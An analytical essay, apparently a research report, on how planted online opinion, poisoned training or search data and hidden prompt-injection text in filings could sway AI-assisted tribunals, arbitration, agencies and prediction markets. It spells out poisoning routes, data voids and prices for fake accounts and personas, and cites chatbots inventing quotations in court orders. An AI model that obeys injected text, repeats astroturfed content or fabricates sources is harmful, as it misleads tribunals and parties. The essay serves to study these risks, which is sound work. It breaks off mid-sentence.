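# Manipulating Public Discourse to Influence AI-Assisted Adjudication

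## How can public text reach an AI-assisted decision?

AI-assisted adjudication means deciding a dispute, claim or application with an AI system that researches, summarises, recommends or rules. The term covers courts and many other settings. Arbitrators adjudicate disputes that companies have agreed to settle privately. Government agencies adjudicate when they grant or refuse permits and disability benefits, and online marketplaces do so when a buyer and seller disagree about whether a parcel arrived. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, need a resolver, which is the person, vote or AI system that decides which side of a bet has won.

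People with a stake in such decisions have always tried to influence whoever makes them. Some AI systems used in these decisions search the open web, where almost anyone can publish. This gives a litigant, company or government a new way to try to influence the outcome, by publishing opinions for the system to find. Whether they would benefit depends first on how outside text gets into the system.

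An invented case makes this easier to follow. A company sells a weedkiller for home gardens, and several thousand gardeners claim that it damaged their lungs. One tribunal hears all the claims. A member of the tribunal asks an AI research assistant what experts and users think of the product, and the assistant searches the web and writes a two-page summary with links. On a gardening forum there is a comment from someone who has sprayed the stuff every spring for fifteen years and never had so much as a cough. The company's public relations agency arranged for that comment to appear. (The claimants' side could plant a comment about a terrible cough just as easily.)

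### What a model learns and what it looks up

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually turn one into an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its predictions get a little better each time. In fine-tuning, they continue with a much smaller set of example questions and good answers, so that the model behaves like an assistant. The text used in both stages is the training data. Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed, and a user cannot inspect them to find the page behind an answer. The training data makes the model more likely to continue a sentence about the weedkiller one way than another.

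A model on its own therefore has no information about last week's events. Retrieval can supply it. After a question is asked, software fetches documents and gives the model their text along with the question, and the model predicts an answer from both. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes two versions. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, the documents usually come from a fixed collection, such as a law firm's own files. The software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A deep-research agent breaks the question into many searches, runs them on the live web, selects from the results and writes a report with citations. The tribunal's assistant is a deep-research agent.

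Many commercial chatbots answer some questions from their training data and others by searching the web, as eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains. A user who does not look for links may never know which the chatbot did.

Public text can reach an AI-assisted decision through the model's training data or through live retrieval. It can also arrive in the documents the parties file, even if the system does no web search. Security researchers use the term "corpus poisoning" for adding or altering documents in a collection so that an AI system using it gives the answer the poisoner wants. The collection may be a training set or the pages a search tool draws on.

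### The training route

Almost anyone who can publish on the web can use this route. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that pretraining data comes from the public web, which outsiders can alter. They add that developers often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied less closely how practical that would be.

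Planted text enters a dataset only if it is on the page when someone copies it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical (2023)* examines this timing problem on Wikipedia, where a malicious edit may last only a few minutes before someone detects it. An edit made at a random moment would probably miss the copy, but Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when a given page will be copied. The same study also describes an attack using expired web addresses. Many datasets circulate as lists of addresses that go unchanged for years, so whoever buys an expired address controls what later users of the list download from it.

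The weedkiller company would have to act very early, because after the copying a developer still has to train and release a model, and the tribunal has to adopt it. The agency might have to post its comment before any gardener has sued.

Training data also dilutes any single comment. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, small by commercial standards, had 13 billion parameters and learned from about 260 billion tokens. A sixty-word comment is about one part in three billion of that. Alone it would almost certainly have no effect on the model, so a campaign by this route needs repetition. How much is an open question. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 documents, but their aim was to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, which is very different from making its assessment of a weedkiller more favorable.

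A forum moderator could notice the comment before it is copied into a dataset, and the people who clean the dataset could notice it before training. Detection is much less likely after training, because the assistant might describe the product as well tolerated without linking to a source that the claimants' lawyers could trace.

### The retrieval route

Anyone can write here too, and the delay is only days or hours. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes how he ranked himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs in an article on his little-visited personal website. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Search engines do not always pick up new text that fast, as Zhang and colleagues caution, and they may drop older pages. Still, a company could wait to post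 its text until the claims were filed, and perhaps until it knew which tribunal would hear them.

Without a website of its own, the agency can still use user-generated content, meaning text that ordinary users can post or edit, such as Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues found that different search phrases keep leading to the same pages, so an agent that invents phrases outsiders cannot predict is less protected than one might expect. One agent they studied fetched the same YouTube video for all eleven questions in a group about comparing products. The weedkiller comment, placed in a thread that already ranks highly in search results, could therefore turn up whatever words the tribunal member used. In the study's simulations, a single sentence was often enough to get a fictitious product into the finished report.

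AI research systems differ widely in how often they cite user-generated content. Across the same 176 questions, it accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4%, or three citations, in OpenAI Deep Research's. These figures cover only cited pages, and an agent may also fetch pages that it never cites.

More people can notice this kind of manipulation than can notice tampering with training data. After an early version of the Cornell Tech team's work became public, the moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that they were under this kind of attack and changed their practices. Volunteers also miss things. Zhang and colleagues recall a single editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history lasted more than a decade. Search companies are another check, and Google's spam policy now names attempts to manipulate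 AI answers. The summary also has links, so a tribunal member could click through and question who the contented gardener is, though Germain doubts that many people click.

The campaign is easiest on subjects about which little has been published. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, used the name "data void" for a subject with so little published on it that a few new pages dominate the search results. Their example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people, for which Bing and Google mostly returned automatically generated pages about weather and property. Someone who put up a site with the town's name in it and put a little effort into its search ranking could reach the front page fairly easily. Publishing early also helps. Another journalist tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain with an article of her own and failed. Germain thinks this was probably because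 several pages already repeated the first story.

Legal questions have voids too. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, gives the example of a French budget adopted by ordinance. This has no precedent, and nobody is sure whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council may review it. Most of the scholarly debate is behind paywalls, but one eminent jurist had argued for the Council of State in a free blog post. When Charlotin put the question to AI models, they relied heavily on that post. Some gave its conclusion as the answer, while others noted that the debate was still open. Charlotin uses the case, without accusing the jurist of anything, to show how hard it is to distinguish a helpful contribution from "jurisquatting", his word for occupying an empty subject with AI readers in mind. He suggests looking at whether the writer has a stake in a pending case, how early the text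 appeared and how much authority its author has. The first test would count against the weedkiller agency, but only if someone discovered its involvement.

### The filings route

Public text can reach the model through the case file. The parties and their lawyers write the filings, and they can add other people's words as exhibits or in expert reports at any time before the filing deadline. The company's lawyers could attach the forum thread as evidence of users' experience, or an expert they hire could quote it. If the tribunal uses its assistant to read the file, the comment reaches the model without a web search.

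Many procedures have a closed record, a rule that the decision may rest only on material the parties have submitted and had a chance to answer. An assistant that follows this rule does not search the web, but public text can still reach it through filed documents and through the model's training data.

The claimants' lawyers are the natural check on such an exhibit, because they receive it and can ask who wrote the comment and demand that the person testify. But this check is weaker if the software reads text that the lawyers can't see, which may happen. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, the American judge Scott Schlegel points out that an AI assistant processes a brief's full text layer, including words that are invisible on the page. Amedeo Rizzo, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues more broadly that once a court uses AI to process a filing, the document affects the software as well as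 the judge (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rizzo on Adversarial Filings*, 2026).

### Persuading, instructing and faking a crowd

Hidden text in a brief is usually an attempt at prompt injection, which means placing text in a document to instruct the AI system reading it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve it. This can work because a language model predicts the next token from all the text it receives, with no built-in boundary between the material it should examine and the instructions it should follow.

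Unlike an instruction to a machine, the forum comment offers a reason to think well of the weedkiller, and a human researcher who came across it might give it some weight too. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a court drew much the same line when it found concealed instructions in real pleadings, describing the hidden text as "not argument addressed to the Court or to the opposing party". A defender can treat any instruction to a machine in a brief as suspicious because it doesn't belong there, but a gardener's opinion is what people expect to find on a gardening forum.

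The problem with the comment is its source. Astroturfing means making a few interested parties look like many independent people. The word plays on "grass roots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial turf. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, trace it to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who is supposed to have used it in 1985 to dismiss the many letters he received opposing a tax on alcohol.

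Astroturfing and disinformation can each occur without the other, although some scholars treat them as the same thing. A politician who publishes a falsehood under their own name is spreading disinformation but not astroturfing. Alloing and colleagues note that an organisation can also astroturf with a sincere message, by posing as an individual to post it. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) argue that the deception in astroturfing lies in the inauthentic crowd, and conclude that the usual methods of detecting disinformation will not catch it.

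Suppose the agency found forty real gardeners who had sprayed for fifteen years without a cough, and paid them to say so on the forum. Every comment would be true, but readers would still be misled. They would think the gardeners had commented independently and treat the comments as evidence of how common lung trouble is. The comments would be almost no evidence of that, because the agency recruited the gardeners for their good health.

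Generative engine optimisation is the practice of writing web content so that AI answer systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. A company that does this openly on its own website is doing ordinary marketing and isn't faking public support, but the same techniques also work for an agency posing as forty unrelated people.

### The four links

For the weedkiller company to get what it wants, four things have to happen.

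1. **A motive.** The company must expect to save more on the claims than the campaign costs, counting the damage if someone exposes it.
2. **Planted text.** The comments have to go up, pass for the work of unconnected gardeners and survive moderation.
3. **Retrieval or learning.** The assistant has to fetch the comments while it works on the question, or its developer must have trained the model on them. With a filed exhibit, the company's lawyers make the delivery themselves.
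4. **A changed decision.** The comments must alter what the assistant tells the tribunal, and the tribunal must then rule differently than it would have done otherwise.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Germain's hot-dog page was retrieved, but no decision was at stake. Zhang and colleagues count separately how often an agent receives a planted passage, cites the page and names the product, because an agent can do one without the others. Even a summary that repeats the contented gardener's story word for word may not affect the decision if the tribunal also has the claimants' lung scans.

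## Which decision systems read online opinion, and why?

Whether the contented gardener's comment can reach the tribunal depends first on what the tribunal lets its software read. Some systems read only what the parties file. Others search the web, and a few are designed to collect public opinion.

### Systems that read only the file

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is a good example of a system with a closed record. The association, a non-profit that has administered private disputes since 1926, launched it in November 2025 for two-party construction cases with no hearing. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the software was trained on the association's own construction awards, which outsiders cannot write, and on examples labelled by experts.

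Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the software that drafts an award and the human arbitrator who reviews it may consider only what the parties have submitted. A claimant pays $2,500, and the two sides take turns filing arguments, evidence and legal authorities, usually with ten business days for each step. The software summarises these filings, and the parties comment on the summaries. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

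The weedkiller claims would not qualify, because the rules allow only two parties and there are several thousand claimants. In a two-party case, the company could still attach the forum thread as an exhibit. The other side would see the exhibit and the software's summary of it. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. If the software gave the thread too much weight at that stage, only the human arbitrator could notice.

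Both sides must agree to use the tool, and hardly anyone did at first. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had produced no awards by March 2026. By early December the association had also opened it to commercial disputes.

Some courts also use AI on their own files. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a tool called MARIA in December 2024 to draft summaries from case papers. A court in Shenzhen, in southern China, began using a language-model system the same year to help judges organise cases and draft judgments. A judge still decides each case in both countries, but text from outside the court can reach these tools through filings or training data.

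### Chatbots in judges' chambers

A court's record can be formally closed while someone on its staff uses a chatbot. This happened in two American federal courts in the summer of 2025. The judges involved explained the incidents that October, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to them.

In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case. Neals (2025), the judge, wrote that the intern had told nobody and had broken the chambers' policy, which was until then unwritten. The court published the resulting draft opinion by mistake on June 30. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers pointed out errors in a letter, and Neals withdrew the opinion. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. Wingate (2025) wrote that the clerk used it to compile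 public information from the court's docket. The court replaced the order after three days.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the two orders, between them, misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants. These errors look like ordinary chatbot fabrications. Neither judge mentions online opinion or says whether the tool searched the web, so their letters are no evidence that anyone planted content for it to find. The letters show that junior staff can bring a general chatbot into a judge's work without the judge or the parties knowing until something goes wrong.

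The remedies would do little against a planted comment. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches a printout of each cited case, which should catch an invented precedent because there would be no case to print. But anyone who looks up the gardener's comment will find it on the forum, exactly as quoted.

Neals has a written ban on generative AI, but he points out that ordinary research tools now come with AI features that users cannot avoid. A clerk who obeys the ban may still read an AI summary at the top of the search results. The federal judiciary as a whole allows judges and their staff to experiment with AI tools under its interim guidance of July 2025.

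Private arbitrators can also be tempted to use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has delegated the arbitrator's role to it.

### A media tribunal and the betting markets

Objection AI was a private company that ruled on whether claims in the news were true. Aron D'Souza, a lawyer who had led the lawsuit that bankrupted the website Gawker, launched it in April 2026 with money from the investor Peter Thiel and others. Prices started at $2,000. Its rulings had no legal force, but the company planned to score individual journalists. It also wanted people to make reporters sign an arbitration agreement before an interview.

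Objection's AI jury consisted of models from five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Popular Information's *An oligarch's dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* reports that human investigators gathered the evidence for the models, which did not simply search the web and vote. Objection said at its launch that any member of the public could file a complaint, that whoever wrote a disputed claim could submit evidence in reply, and that the whole record would go online. Outsiders therefore had at least two ways to put text before the jury: they could submit it, if they had written the disputed article, or publish it where an investigator was likely to look. In the second case, an investigator would have had to believe the text before the models read it.

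One early case concerned the conspiracy theory that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is a man. The theory has a large online following, but one of the company's models rejected it with 89% confidence. This result is mildly reassuring about popular falsehoods, but journalists had been debunking this one for years, and no one would have debunked a planted story about an obscure product.

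According to Talking Biz News, the company told one journalist that it had dozens of cases. But more than two weeks after the launch, its own employees had started every case it had made public. The site came down in late May, with a notice about rebuilding for an "epistemic and primary sourced future". In *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, D'Souza told Parmar (2026) that the site came down because customers wanted more complex investigations and would pay more for them. The site does not appear to have relaunched.

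Prediction markets have a stronger reason to read the web. A contract may pay out on whether a minister resigns by Friday, and its terms often say that a consensus of credible news reports will decide the answer. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, someone proposes an answer, and if others dispute it, holders of a digital token called UMA vote. In 2025 UMA's developers introduced an experimental AI agent that searches for evidence online and recommends an answer, which people could still overrule. If a market let such an agent settle bets alone, bettors could profit by changing what it found online. Bettors have already tried to influence settlements made by people.

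### When the law asks what people think

Opinion is poor evidence on the main issue in the weedkiller case, because whether the product damages lungs is a medical question. But suppose the label says "use only in a well-ventilated place" and a claimant sprayed in a shed with the door open. The tribunal has a legal reason to consider what ordinary people say and do when it decides whether the shed counted as well ventilated and whether a sensible gardener should have worn a mask.

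The US Supreme Court said in a 2015 case, quoted by Tobia et al. (2025), that numerous legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would think or expect. American obscenity law refers to community standards. Courts in trademark cases consider whether buyers are likely to confuse one brand with another, and companies pay for surveys to prove such confusion. Faking public opinion is more useful to a litigant in these cases, because public opinion is part of what the tribunal has to determine.

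The liveliest debate about AI concerns ordinary meaning. Courts generally give the words of a contract their plain and ordinary sense, and *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* describes this as a long-standing rule for insurance policies in Colorado. Judges usually consult dictionaries to find that meaning, and in 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that they might consult language models as well.

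In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline, a child was hurt on it, and the insurer refused to cover the claim. One issue was whether the installation counted as "landscaping". Newsom asked chatbots, which answered that it could. Their answers did not affect the outcome. The landscaper lost because of what the insurance application said and a quirk of Alabama law, as *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation* explains. Newsom agreed with that result and discussed chatbots in a separate concurring opinion, which is not binding.

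Newsom's argument for using chatbots is that they learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing, so they may reflect how people really use a word. He also considered whether lawyers, judges and would-be litigants might manipulate them. They could keep rewording a question until the chatbot gives the answer they want. Newsom did not think this was new, since lawyers already shop around for dictionary definitions. Prospective litigants, perhaps including the AI companies themselves, could also corrupt the text on which the models train. He thought that was possible but incredibly difficult, according to Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes Modest Proposal*.

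He was probably right about a word like "landscaping" and a model working from memory, because people have used the word in millions of documents. His claim may not hold if the model runs a search before answering, or if the phrase in dispute is much rarer. Very few people have written about whether a ground-level trampoline is landscaping, so a search on that question would probably run into a data void.

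In a later case, *DeLeon*, Newsom repeatedly asked models the same question about the words "physically restrained" and got slightly different answers. He came to think the variation usefully reflected the variety in people's speech, rather like a broad survey. Critics writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reply that the answers come from one model with one set of training data, so asking it ten times is nothing like asking ten people. Their objection applies even if nobody tries to manipulate the answers.

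The objection also matters for manipulation. A survey researcher chooses whom to ask, and forty invented gardeners have no address where they could be interviewed. A language model or search tool instead draws on published text, and the agency can publish as much as it likes under any number of names.

Judges face the same problem when they decide whether someone was careless. They must compare what the person did with what a reasonable person would have done, often with little to go on except their own intuition. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether language models could help by repeating three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, with models in place of people. As in the original experiments, Arbel randomly assigned the simulated respondents different versions of a scenario to measure the effect of each change. Across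 nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced patterns in the human results. In judging negligence, for example, both people and models gave more weight to whether others normally took a precaution than to how its cost compared with the harm it would prevent, which is the test that textbooks teach.

If planted posts can shift a model's answers, a weedkiller company that wants to blame the gardeners could post that everyone wears a mask, while the claimants would favor the message that nobody does. Arbel's experiments measured how closely models' answers match people's, and they do not establish whether planted posts would shift those answers. Arbel proposes the method as a check on judges' intuitions and warns that results need validation and may change with the wording of a prompt.

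Miller and Perry, in *The Reasonable Person*, argue that the standard of reasonableness has to come from an ethical commitment, such as welfare or equal freedom, and that defining it by observed practice or belief is logically unacceptable. On their view, a tribunal that asks a model what gardeners think about masks is measuring the wrong thing, and fake posts about masks should have no influence on the standard. Tobia and colleagues use a cross-cultural study to test whether ordinary people share a common core meaning of "reasonable", a word legal theorists usually treat as too vague to have one. If people do share one, a model might be able to learn it. In practice, tribunals will probably keep asking both what people do and what they ought to do, so a campaign of fake posts could still have some influence.

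### Agencies and public text

Government agencies often have to ask for public opinion. An American agency that proposes a new rule must generally publish it for comment and consider the relevant replies. A popular subject can attract far more replies than staff can read, so agencies use software to remove duplicates and sort the rest into themes. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool grouped the answers and officials checked its work. Outsiders can submit comments to a consultation directly, so they don't need to plant anything on the web. Fake comments are older than these tools, but AI sorting adds a new target, because a campaign might get its complaint listed as a major theme even if it can't win the argument.

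Immigration screening can use text that people wrote for other readers, whereas comments on a rule are written for the agency. Accounts of this screening often fail to separate what software did from what people did. In March 2025 news reports described "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that would use AI to search foreign students' social-media accounts for support of Hamas. That July, a federal court in Boston heard *AAUP v. Rubio*, a challenge by university teachers to the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. Much of the testimony concerned work done by people. Peter Hatch, an official in the investigations branch of the Department of Homeland Security, described a team of analysts who had worked through thousands of names and written reports on some of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes dossiers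 on people it accuses of hatred of Israel, Jews or the United States.

Hatch said that the analysts did not treat the site as authoritative and checked its material themselves. But by publishing a list, unknown outsiders had still influenced whom the government investigated. The testimony shows that officials will start from partisan material on the open web when it is convenient. It does not show that an AI system read the dossiers or that they were written for one, but an AI system with the same task could find the same pages much faster.

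Asylum decisions rely on another kind of public text. An official deciding whether someone can safely go home needs to know, for example, how the police there treat a religious minority. In a pilot that the British Home Office evaluated in 2025, caseworkers could put such questions to an AI search assistant, which looked for answers in the government's own country reports and guidance. The caseworkers still made the decisions. Outsiders can't edit those reports, but the officials who compile them use news articles and the findings of charities and international bodies. A government that wanted its country to look safe would have to get its story into one of those sources and then persuade the compilers to include it. That is much harder than posting on a forum, but a story that got through could affect every claim from that country.

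The table gives the latest date for which there is a clear account of each system.

| System | What it reads | Can outsiders write to it? | Does a person decide? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA AI Arbitrator | The two parties' submissions | Only if a party files their text | Yes, an arbitrator who can rewrite the draft | Open to construction and commercial cases, December 2026 |
| Court tools in Brazil and Shenzhen | Mainly case papers | Mostly through filings | Yes, a judge | In use since 2024 |
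| General chatbots used by judges' staff | Training data, user's documents and often the web | Yes | Yes, though the judge may not know about the chatbot | Neals bans them for opinions; federal guidance of July 2025 allows experiments |
| Objection AI | Evidence from investigators and from authors who reply | Yes, but an investigator usually stands in between | No, an AI jury, without legal force | Offline since May 2026 |
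| UMA's experimental AI agent | News and other web pages | Yes | Yes, token holders can overrule it | Experimental in 2025 |
| Language models as a guide to meaning or reasonableness | Training data and sometimes the web | Yes, more easily if the model searches | Yes, a judge | A proposal, with isolated use by judges |
| AI sorting of public comments | Comments sent to the agency | Yes, by design | Yes, officials | British trial in 2025 |
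| Social-media screening of foreign students | Public posts and websites | Yes | Yes, officials | Reports of AI use in March 2025; testimony about human analysts that July |
| Home Office asylum search | Government country reports and guidance | Only through the sources that officials use | Yes, a caseworker | Pilot evaluated in 2025 |

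## When does a manipulation campaign pay?

Even where outsiders can write to a decision system, they need a reason to go to the trouble. For someone who cares only about money, a campaign pays when

n × V × d > C + q × S

The left side is the expected gain, where n is the number of cases the campaign affects, V is the amount at stake in each, and d is the change in the chance of winning. On the right, C is the cost of the campaign, q is the chance that someone exposes it, and S is what exposure would cost the campaigner in penalties, lost cases and lost customers.

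Suppose 400 of the weedkiller claims are close enough for the AI summary to matter, and each is worth $250,000, so the company has $100 million at stake. If planted comments raise its chance of winning each claim by two percentage points, it saves $2 million on average. A claimant whose own campaign worked equally well would gain 2% of $250,000, or $5,000.

The two points are an assumption, and d is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Zhang and colleagues measured an earlier step in the chain. They simulated 460 questions about risky supplements and found that altering a single page could get a fake compound recommended in 10% of the reports. If the gardener's comment had the same 10% chance of getting into the tribunal's summary, it would have to improve the company's odds by twenty points each time it got in to average two points overall. That is a large effect to expect from the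 comment, since the gardener has never had a cough.

### What a campaign costs

Several marketing firms sell Reddit mentions to companies that want AI systems to cite them. According to eMarketer's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions. At that starting price, each mention costs $25 to $71, and a year's campaign costs $30,000.

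ReddGrow, another vendor, charges per persona. A basic plan costs $159 a month, and each Reddit persona costs another $200. A persona has its own identity and posting history and can make ten replies a day. The company advertises one of them, a calm "Industry Observer", as "the voice that gets cited". Forty personas, enough for the forty gardeners, would cost $8,159 a month, including the basic plan. For another $100 a month, the customer can track how AI systems answer 100 questions about its brand. A litigant could use such a service to check whether its comments were influencing the answers, at least on commercial systems, and stop paying if they weren't.

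Doing the work in-house is cheaper still. Opening a fake account usually requires a code sent by text message to a real phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of a code in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. Codes for forty American accounts would cost about $10 if they all worked. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, a buyer who paid for every failure would spend about $50 to get forty working accounts. One of the researchers had found in an earlier study that ten euros bought around 200 fake comments on a typical social media post.

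A fake comment can cost five cents or seventy dollars. Part of the difference is presumably that the more expensive comments are more likely to survive moderation. WordAgents tells customers in *Reddit Brand Mentions Service to Build Awareness and Get Mentioned by AI* that moderators almost always take comments with links for advertisements and quickly delete them, and that "a deleted comment has zero value". If moderators delete half of what an agency posts, each surviving comment costs twice the list price.

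These are prices for promoting brands, and a litigant would probably pay more for secrecy and for someone who understood the case. Even so, at $30,000 a year, the company would break even if the campaign raised its chance of winning each of the 400 claims by only 0.03 percentage points. A lone claimant spending the same amount would need a 12-point increase.

### What exposure costs

Moderators remove much promotional material without finding out who paid for it. Reddit reported catching 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing 'slop' with its own AI*. The same article quotes the head of an agency who had got clients' posts into ChatGPT within a day, though Reddit later removed some of them. For the weedkiller company, such a deletion only adds to C, because the agency has to post again. The company incurs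 S only if somebody, perhaps the claimants' lawyers or a former employee of the agency, connects the comments to it. Nobody knows how often that happens, because campaigns that stay secret aren't counted.

A small chance of exposure does little to deter a company with $2 million to gain. After paying $30,000 for the campaign, the company is still $1.97 million ahead. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $39 million for the campaign to lose money on average.

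However, the company's many cases also give it more to lose if the campaign is exposed. Suppose the tribunal discovered the campaign, stopped trusting the company's evidence and became ten percentage points less likely to rule for it in each of the 400 claims. That would cost the company $10 million, and the campaign would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 20%.

The claimant's gain is more easily lost. If she buys one month of mentions for $2,500 and gets her two points, she comes out $2,500 ahead. Her claim has even odds, so it is worth $125,000 to her on average. If exposure would make her lose the claim, a 2% chance of exposure cancels the gain.

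### Repeat players

A dispute can be routine for one side and a once-in-a-lifetime event for the other. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) calls these parties repeat players and one-shotters. A one-shotter, such as a spouse in a divorce or a person hurt in a car accident, rarely goes to court. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, fights many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. Galanter saw the two types as ends of a scale, and the weedkiller company and the gardener are close to opposite ends.

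Several of the advantages Galanter identified for repeat players apply to planted text. Repeat players have low start-up costs for each new case, and the company pays once for comments that could help it in all 400 cases. They can also spend more on a case than it is worth to get a rule that will help them later. Galanter quotes a study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could afford to put $40,000 of lawyers' time into a case it could have settled for $10,000. A forum thread can also help in later cases, because it stays online and the next tribunal's assistant may find it too, although it sets no legal precedent.

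Another advantage that Galanter attributes to repeat players is weaker here. A repeat player can play the odds, risking a heavy loss in some cases for a better average result over the whole series, while a one-shotter tends to avoid the worst outcome. That works best when the cases are separate, but one tribunal hears all the weedkiller claims, so exposure of the campaign in one case could damage every one of them.

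Galanter noted that one-shotters have an advantage too, because they can fight without worrying about reprisals from an opponent they never expect to meet again. The claimants may also share a repeat player of their own. A law firm that represents all 400 of them for a third of their winnings would gain about $667,000 from a two-point shift, so its incentive would be much closer to the company's.

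Epp's *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* distinguishes two sources of advantage in Galanter's argument, wealth and repeat play. Repeat play probably matters more for planted text, because many litigants could afford $2,500 but very few have 400 cases to spread that cost over.

### When both sides campaign

The example so far assumes that the claimants do nothing. The economist Gordon Tullock studied what happens when rivals spend money competing for the same prize, as lobbyists do. In the simplest version of his contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so if the company spends x and the claimants spend y, the company's chance is x / (x + y). Neither side gets its money back, whoever wins.

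Suppose the claimants act together through their law firm, and the assistant will adopt either their account of the weedkiller or the company's. The difference is worth $2 million to each side. If the company spends x and the claimants spend y, the company's chance of winning is x / (x + y), so its expected gain is $2 million × x / (x + y) − x. To maximize that gain, it should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when $2 million × y / (x + y)² = 1. The claimants face the same problem, so both sides spend the same amount. Setting x = y gives x = $500,000, a quarter of the prize.

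The table assumes that the claimants are already spending $500,000.

| Company spends | Chance of winning | Average winnings | Left after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 33% | $667,000 | $417,000 |
| $500,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| $750,000 | 60% | $1,200,000 | $450,000 |

When the company and the claimants each spend $500,000, neither can do better by spending more or less. Together they spend $1 million, and the odds stay even. If both had spent nothing, the odds would have been the same and each would have saved $500,000. But neither can risk being the only one to spend nothing, because in this contest that side is certain to lose.

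The result changes if the stakes are unequal. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, uses the example of two political parties that value winning office differently and compete by advertising. If the contest is instead between the company, with $2 million to gain, and a single claimant, with $5,000 to gain, the same calculation has the company spending about $4,975 and the claimant about $12. The company wins more than 99% of the time, and it can spend so little because the claimant has too little at stake to justify spending more. This may be the more realistic danger where claimants don't organise.

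Real spending may be far from these figures. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) explains that lobbyists often spend very little relative to the prize, while people in laboratory experiments sometimes spend more than it is worth. Economists have attributed the low spending to risk aversion, unequal stakes, uncertainty about the number of rivals and the difficulty of acting as a group. Dickson and colleagues show that both patterns could follow from one assumption, that each extra dollar of a prize matters less to people than the one before. People would then spend a larger share of a small prize's value than of a large one's.

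Detection also puts a practical limit on a campaign's size. At the agency's prices, $500,000 would buy between 7,000 and 20,000 mentions of a garden weedkiller, which someone on the forum would notice.

### Can fake praise make a forum more informative?

The truth about the product has no effect on who wins Tullock's contest, but it does affect the outcome in the model Dellarocas (2006) studied in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*. Consumers read a forum to judge a product before buying it. The honest posts give an imperfect picture of its quality, and the firm, which knows the real quality, can pay to add anonymous praise. Consumers can't tell which posts are fake, but they know that firms do this, and they allow for it. Aköz, Arbatli and Celik (2020), in *Manipulation through Biased Product Reviews*, note that the model also assumes that consumers all value quality equally,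 though their other tastes differ, and that they learn nothing about quality from the price.

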